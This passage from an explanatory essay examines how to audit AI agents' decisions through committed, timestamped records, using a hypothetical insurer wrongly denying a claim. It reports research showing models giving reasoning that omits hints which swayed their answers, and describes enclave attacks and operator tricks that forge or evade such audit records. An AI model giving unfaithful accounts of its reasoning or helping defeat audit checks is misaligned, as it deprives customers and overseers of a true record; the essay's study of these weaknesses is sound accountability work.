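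In June the project called version 0.1 a draft and a developer preview, and warned of incompatible changes before version 1.0. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems also download packages, so the number of users is unclear. It is also uncertain who will lead the technical work. The August announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

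### Attacks on enclaves

Proxies, guardrail proofs and TRACE records all depend on the hardware keeping its attestation key secret and its enclaves intact. In 2025 and 2026 researchers repeatedly showed that it may do neither:

| Attack | Products | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Physical access and about $50 of parts | Secrets from protected memory |
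| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical access and about $1,000 of equipment | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory, and through them Nvidia's confidential computing | Physical access, control of the operating system and under $1,000 of equipment | Attestation keys |
| StackWarp (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Secrets, and control of the protected machine |
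| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host's software | Full access to protected memory, and forged attestations |
| Root key extraction (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan with SEV-SNP | Code running in the chip's security processor | The seed of its attestation keys |

The three attacks from 2025 use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. Earlier estimates put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the deterministic memory encryption in current server chips. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, so an observer can learn from the repetitions. An older version of SGX for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption with every write. Restoring that protection requires changing the hardware.

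TEE.fail is the most damaging of the three for AI records. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. With those keys, they could run unprotected AI workloads and still pass Nvidia's attestation. They could do this without breaking the Nvidia chip because the processor next to it attests to part of the system. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier quotes an account in which the attack takes three minutes.

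Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise their products will prevent physical attacks, SecurityWeek reported, and neither planned a fix, according to SC Media. That position is defensible when a hospital rents machines from a large cloud provider and wants to keep the provider from reading its data. It is much less reassuring for a commit-then-reveal record, because the operator is the party under suspicion. If Birch runs the enclave on a server in its own basement, it has the physical access needed to carry out such an attack.

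The 2026 attacks on AMD's chips do not require soldering. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Fabricked, an attack from ETH Zurich, worked every time in the researchers' tests and could forge the attestation reports that customers rely on. SecurityWeek reports that AMD rated another attack, StackWarp, low severity and provided patches. AMD published fixes dated 12 August for two more attacks, Mior and Skyfall, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that server makers won't get the complete firmware until November for Skyfall and December for Mior. In September the same outlet reported DDRop, an attack on both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP.

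Updating firmware doesn't always restore trust in a machine's attestations. AMD ties each attestation key to a firmware version, so a machine with old firmware shouldn't be able to pass as an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the seed behind these keys from first-generation SEV-SNP chips, and anyone who has the seed can sign attestations as any firmware version.

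The machine's location therefore matters a great deal. *TEE Anchor* points out that well-guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, and proposes that organisations endorse the enclaves they are responsible for. An ordinary attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not where it is, so a verifier who wants assurance about its location needs the cloud provider to confirm that the chip belongs to it. Amazon signs the attestations for its Nitro enclaves itself, which provides this confirmation but requires the verifier to trust Amazon.

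### What a stolen attestation key can do

An extracted attestation key lets Birch sign false new commitments, but it doesn't let Birch change one that an outside authority has already timestamped. Suppose Birch's enclave committed on 3 March to the reason "customer has claimed too often", and Birch extracts the machine's attestation key in April. Birch can then produce a statement that the approved program created a certain signing key, use that key to sign the paragraph about slow leaks, and write any date inside the record. But it can't get a March timestamp token for the new digest or make the paragraph match the old digest.

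This protection fails if Birch timestamps only the digest. On 3 March the manager could write the paragraph by hand, hash it and get a timestamp token without using an enclave. In April Birch would use the stolen key to make an attestation for that digest. The verifier would see a March date and a valid enclave signature, although no enclave handled the text. Alder therefore has to hash the commitment, the enclave's signature and the attestation together, and have that digest timestamped.

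This is much worse if Birch stole the key before 3 March or could change the enclave's memory while the program was running. Birch can then put the false paragraph into the record before the program hashes it. The record's digest gets a genuine March token, and the opening in May matches. The hash binds Birch to the false text from the start, so no later check of the hash, the date or the signature can expose it.

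A verifier usually can't tell when a key was stolen, because an attestation signed by a thief looks like any other. The publication date of an attack is a poor guide to when the theft happened, since the weakness was in the chips before researchers announced it. A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key only after learning of the theft. Even an attacker who can only read the enclave's memory can expose customers' claims, because the memory contains both the claims and the nonces that hide them.

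### Running the model again

A verifier can check the result without special hardware by running the same model on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Alder would have to commit to the exact model, the full prompt, the settings and any random seed. Birch shouldn't choose the seed, because Birch could then try seeds until the model denied the claim. A later drand value combined with the claim number would work as the seed.

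Fixed settings still don't guarantee identical text. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order of the additions. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the text after that word then differs too.

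In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The model was set to always pick the most likely next word. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the team rewrote the calculations so that the size of the group of requests processed together no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds instead of 26.

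If a verifier reruns the model and gets exactly the committed text, that is strong evidence that the model can produce this text from these inputs. A mismatch on ordinary servers is only weak evidence of fraud, because small rounding differences can change the output. A verifier can also feed the committed text back into the model and check how likely each word was, which takes a single pass and tolerates those differences. This check could detect a paragraph that a manager wrote in his own style, but probably not a change from "weeks" to "months".

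Outsiders can rerun a model themselves only if its weights are public. For Claude or GPT, they would need the provider to keep the old version and run it for them. Grigor and colleagues also consider having a committee repeat every calculation, but reject this because it would take too much computation for large models. A claims dispute needs only one repetition, months after the event.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

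A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a given output from a given input without revealing the model's weights. The prover translates the model's calculations into a very large set of equations and derives a short proof that all of them hold. The verifier checks this proof without running the model and doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer, a notary or Birch.

Grigor and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes between 100 and 10,000 times as long as the calculation itself. For a model call that takes two seconds, the proof would take between about three minutes and five and a half hours. Their example is LeNet-5, a network with 61,000 parameters, for which a proof takes about 15 seconds. They give this as the time per token, but LeNet-5 classifies images and produces no tokens, so they presumably mean the time per image.

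They also write that optimised systems can handle only models about the size of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters). That seems too pessimistic. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented zkLLM, a system designed for language models, and reported generating a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. The largest commercial models are still far bigger, and their providers would have to generate the proofs because nobody else has the weights.

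The computation needed for a proof matters less for commit-then-reveal records than for most uses, because Alder doesn't need the proof before it sends the denial. It can commit on 3 March to the input, the output and a digest of the weights, and generate a proof only if the customer sues. Even several hours of computing would cost little compared with a lawsuit. But Alder has to plan for this in March, because proof systems usually replace a model's decimal arithmetic with whole numbers, which can change its answers. Alder's agent would have to make the original decision with the same whole-number version, or the proof might be for a different text from the one Alder committed to.

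## Whether the committed reasoning produced the decision

Birch's manager can still type "deny this one" before the agent commits. If he does so at 9:50 on 3 March, Birch can get a timestamp token for a paragraph about slow leaks at 9:52 and deliver the denial at 10:02. Every cryptographic check passes, although the slow leak had nothing to do with the manager's choice.

A timestamp can show that Birch wrote a justification after the action, but not that Birch wrote it after the choice and before the action. The token dates the text and the customer's mail server dates the denial, but nobody outside Birch can date the choice. An earlier deadline for the commitment wouldn't help, because the manager could decide earlier too.

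The same thing can happen without a manager. A language model usually writes its reasoning, or chain of thought, before its answer. But it processes the whole claim file before it writes anything, and by then a denial may already be certain. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) call such text post-hoc reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They write that although the model produces the reasoning before the answer, "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one". Alder could therefore run an honest agent, keep an accurate log, and still commit to reasons that had no effect on the decision.

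### Experiments on faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Researchers measure it by changing the prompt or the reasoning and seeing how this affects the answer, because reading the text isn't enough.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts that pushed models towards a particular answer, such as worked examples whose correct answer was always (A), or a suggested answer from the user. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks, and the models justified their wrong answers without mentioning these features.

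Yanda Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
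2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, treat the hint as having influenced it.
4. Have another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

Across 498 questions and 41,832 runs, hints in the text changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. It was 79.4% when the hint was an answer supposedly taken from a stolen answer key, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and only 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

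These percentages are uncertain. A second judging method gave 82.6% overall, and 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Chen's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Each question had only one run without a hint, so some switches may be due to chance.

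At Birch, a manager's note in the claim form is most like the professor's opinion. Suppose the verifier thinks it equally likely that the note did or didn't sway the model, and then sees that the committed reasoning never mentions it. If models acknowledge such a note 53.9% of the time when it sways them and never otherwise, the chance that it swayed this decision falls from 50% to

0.461 ÷ (0.461 + 1) ≈ 32%

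With Chen's figure of 25% for Claude, the probability that the note affected the decision falls only to 43%. The note's absence from the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it had no effect, even before allowing for the difference between exam questions and insurance claims.

#### Changing the reasoning instead of the prompt

Lanham and colleagues changed the model's reasoning while keeping the question the same. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer from what remained. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. In another test, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. The eight tasks ranked in almost the same order on both tests by how much the answer depended on the reasoning.

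The model used its reasoning most on problems it found hard without it. On the easiest science questions, it scored 96% with or without reasoning. If this carries over to insurance, the committed reasons are least likely to have produced the decision on routine claims, which probably make up most of Alder's log.

This test can use Alder's own record, unlike a hint experiment. A verifier could remove the paragraph about slow leaks and see whether the model still denies the claim. If it does, the model didn't need the paragraph, but the paragraph may still be accurate. The model may have recognised a slow leak at once and then correctly described what it had recognised. Lanham and colleagues accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful.

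*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines corrupting individual reasoning steps with measuring the model's internal states. It uses only samples with correct final answers, whereas a customer who sues usually thinks the decision was wrong.

#### Leaving something out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning, since any short explanation leaves out some of what influenced the answer. In their tests on three small models, the hint method labelled at least 80% of the reasoning unfaithful, but other methods often gave different results. Making one Llama model unlearn a single reasoning step changed its answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

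They also found that a hint can influence a decision through reasoning that never mentions the hint. At Birch, the manager's note might lead the model to focus on the dripping and ignore a photograph of a burst joint, and the model might then deny the claim because of the dripping. The committed reasons would have contributed to the denial, but the customer would still want to know about the note.

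Their argument from repeated sampling helps Alder less because Alder commits to a single sample. When they sampled up to 16 chains of thought per question from one of the models, at least one chain included a mention of the professor's opinion for close to 90% of questions. If each sample had a 13% chance of including a mention of the opinion, 16 samples would include one about 89% of the time, but a single committed record would still omit it 87% of the time.

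#### Right answers with wrong reasons

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a statement followed from a set of facts and rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly rejected 91 statements that lacked a necessary fact, but only 11% of its reasoning traces named that fact. It also rejected 97 of 100 statements that did follow, citing conditions as missing that were in the prompt. Many of its 91 correct answers were therefore probably luck. (GPT-5.5 extracted the reasons from the traces, and the researchers checked 10% of them by hand.)

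A wrong reason can still be faithful, because the model may have reached its answer by the bad argument it wrote down. But the experiment shows that a correct denial is poor evidence for the reasons committed with it.

### What Alder can commit to

In most of these experiments, the researchers could read the model's full reasoning, which Alder may not be able to get. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation stated in November 2026 that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. A different model writes the summary, and many newer models return an empty field unless the customer asks for a summary. OpenAI doesn't expose raw reasoning either and provides summaries only on request.

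Open-weight models are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells companies that host its open-weight model how to return the raw text. Alder could also run such a model itself.

| What Alder hashes | What a matching hash and token prove | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | This text existed by the token's date | Whether it led to the decision |
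| A provider's summary | This summary existed by then | Also what the summary left out or changed |
| Encrypted reasoning | This encrypted block existed by then | Also what the block contains |
| The explanation in the answer | This explanation existed by then | Also whether it resembles the hidden reasoning |

The choice of which text to commit can matter a great deal. Using a rough keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement in their answers, though a simpler explanation is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question has little room for it. Either way, an operator that commits only to the final answer leaves out most of these admissions. These figures don't cover provider summaries.

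Alder should commit to the encrypted reasoning even though Alder can't read it. The encrypted block adds little to the record's size, and a court might one day persuade the provider to decrypt it. Alder has to keep the block itself, and the provider may no longer have the key by then.

The encrypted block may also help to test the log. When a customer sends Claude's reasoning back to continue a conversation, Anthropic uses the block to verify that Claude generated the reasoning. On several recent models, the block also fails a check if somebody has changed an earlier message. If Birch edited "deny this one" out of a message before disclosing the conversation, a verifier who had Birch resend the disclosed version with the original block might get an error. OpenAI has a similar check on its newest models, but deleting a whole message doesn't by itself trigger it, so Birch could remove an instruction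 that was a separate message. Both companies built these checks for continuing conversations, and an auditor can't count on them still working years later.

### Tests of a single record

A commitment makes the reasons easier to test because it fixes them, along with the digest of the claim file, before Birch knows which questions a verifier will ask.

#### Comparing the reasons with the inputs

The easiest test is to read the claim file. If the recorded reasoning is that the plumber found months of dripping, the verifier confirms that the file matches the input digest and checks the report for that finding. This test would have caught the error when DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote that facts in the prompt were missing. Software can do some of this checking, as in Zhu and Wang's checks against facts held on a server, but a person has to decide what an ambiguous report means.

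The verifier should also look for things in the file that the reasons ignore. If a staff note recommended denial and the reasons don't mention it, the verifier should ask Birch about it, though the omission proves little. If the manager gave the order by telephone, the file won't contain it. A true statement about slow leaks will also pass this test whether or not it mattered to anyone.

#### Changing an input and running the model again

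If the slow leak was the reason, the decision should change when the leak changes and stay the same when something irrelevant changes. The verifier can prepare several versions of the claim file:

| Version of the file | Expected decision if the slow leak was the reason |
|---|---|
| Original | Deny |
| The report describes a pipe that burst that morning | Approve |
| The customer has made no earlier claims | Deny |
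| The manager's note is gone | Deny |

If the model still denies the claim when the slow leak is changed to a sudden burst, the slow leak wasn't necessary for the denial. If it approves the claim when the note is removed, the note was necessary. The verifier should choose these changes after Birch has committed, because otherwise Birch could search for reasons that happen to pass these tests.

A model's output can vary from run to run, so the verifier needs to run each version many times. Even if all 30 runs of one version end in denial, the model might still approve that version almost 10% of the time.

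Even a clear result needs interpretation. If the customer's policy had also lapsed, the model would deny the claim after a sudden burst too, even though the slow leak was a genuine and sufficient reason for the original denial. Editing only the plumber's report can also leave photographs in the file that contradict it, and the model may react to the contradiction. Finally, the runs show how the model tends to decide, which may differ from what happened in the one run on 3 March.

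The test also uses only the inputs that Birch discloses. If the manager's order is missing from the file, the new runs take place without it. The outcome then depends on the facts of the claim:

- If the pipe really leaked slowly, the model will probably deny the claim anyway, and Birch will pass.
- If the pipe burst, the model will probably approve the claim, and Birch will have to explain why its record contains a denial.

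The test is therefore most useful to customers with good claims. It can miss the manager's order when the policy would have justified the denial anyway.

#### Checking what the reasoning predicts

A reason for one decision often implies how similar cases should be decided. If Alder's record gives a leak of several weeks as sufficient grounds for denial, Alder should also have denied similar claims from other customers. A verifier can open those records and compare the outcomes. If Birch approved 40 of 50 such claims, the stated rule doesn't explain why it denied this one.

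Some reasoning also includes predictions. A trading agent may write that it is buying because it expects an interest-rate cut on Thursday and will sell if the cut doesn't come. On Friday anyone can check whether it sold. Whether it sold is better evidence about its reasons than whether the cut came, because an agent can predict correctly for a bad reason or be wrong despite sound reasoning.

This test needs a reasonably complete set of records, since Birch could otherwise open only the claims that fit. The cases also have to be similar enough to compare, and Birch can nearly always find some difference between two burst-pipe claims. Vague reasoning, such as "The claim does not meet the policy conditions", is hard to test because it predicts almost nothing.

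### CPAP's procedural and counterfactual levels

Two of CPAP's four levels of autonomy depend on how the agent reached its decision. At the procedural level, the decision followed a process of deliberation that the agent itself started, and the company calls this the standard for insurance and regulation. At the counterfactual level, the decision would have been different with altered inputs "in articulable ways". The company considers that the standard for defending against liability. (The highest level concerns whether decisions fit the agent's commitments over long periods.)

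In the procedural level, "followed" could mean that the decision came after the reasoning or that it resulted from it. CPAP can provide evidence that an agent wrote its reasoning before it acted, but it can't establish that the reasoning produced the decision, which an insurer or regulator would presumably want to know. On Lanham and colleagues' easiest tasks, nearly every answer would have come after some deliberation, but over 90% of the time the deliberation didn't change the answer.

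Birch's agent fails this level if the gateway logged the manager's instruction, because the agent didn't start the process. If the manager bypassed the gateway, the agent appears to pass. The result depends on whether the input log is complete, and the commitment to the reasoning adds little.

Faithful CoT, a design Young describes, makes the link between reasons and decision much stronger. The model translates a question into a small program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The program therefore demonstrably determines the outcome, as the fixed rules do in CPAP's decision kernel. But the model's reading of the plumber's report remains as unproven as it is in CPAP, and Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that can't be translated into a program.

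The counterfactual level is the better of the two definitions because a verifier can test it. A log of one run isn't enough for this, since it contains only one set of inputs, so somebody has to run the model again on altered files. The result is subject to all the limits of that test.

The words "in articulable ways" also need a strict reading. Suppose Birch's manager tells the agent to deny anyone with more than two earlier claims and to cite a slow leak. The decision changes with the inputs, and Birch could describe the pattern afterwards. But the agent should pass only if its decision changes in the ways its committed reasons imply, and this decision depends on the number of earlier claims instead.

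### The case for committing to reasons anyway

o1Labs' *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* calls proving an agent's reasoning "a dead end", because nobody can prove a judgment cryptographically. The company, which is building cryptographic receipts for agents' actions, would rather prove that every action stayed inside limits that a person approved beforehand. That works well for a spending limit or a list of forbidden trades. It does little for Birch's customer, because Birch authorised its agent to deny claims, and a wrongful denial can stay within every limit.

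Committing to reasons can help the customer even if they aren't the real reasons for the decision, and nobody has to find out what went on inside the model. Once Birch has committed to the slow leak as its reason, it can't tell the customer in May that the real problem was a late premium without contradicting its own record. If the plumber's report describes a sudden burst, Birch has to explain a dated false statement. Courts in some US states already limit insurers' ability to change their grounds for a denial during a lawsuit, and a committed record would make such a change easier to prove.

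Chang and Chang (2026) make a similar argument in *TRACE*, which is unrelated to OPAQUE's specification of the same name. They propose that an agent write a structured record before making any lasting change, listing its claim, the evidence for it, the tests it passed or failed, and what is still missing. They compare the record to an aircraft's flight recorder, which makes an investigation possible but doesn't fly the plane. They argue that such a record makes the consequences of a model's reasoning attributable and open to challenge, but doesn't make the model more accurate. Their proposal has no experimental results yet.

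Operators will adapt if committed reasons can be used against them. Birch could tell its agent to write only that the claim "falls outside the terms of cover", which would be hard to contradict. The record format should therefore require the policy clause, the page of the document that supports each fact, and at least one change that would have reversed the decision. For Alder, that last field might read "approve if the pipe burst without warning". Birch could fill in that field dishonestly, but it would then have committed to a prediction about its model that the customer's lawyer can test.

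A paragraph with a matching hash and a date before the denial looks more trustworthy than an ordinary log entry, so a judge may mistake it for evidence of why Birch denied the claim. Birch's lawyers would have reason to encourage that mistake. The commitment is much stronger evidence against Birch, when the paragraph turns out to be false or inconsistent with Birch's other decisions, than it is in Birch's favour.
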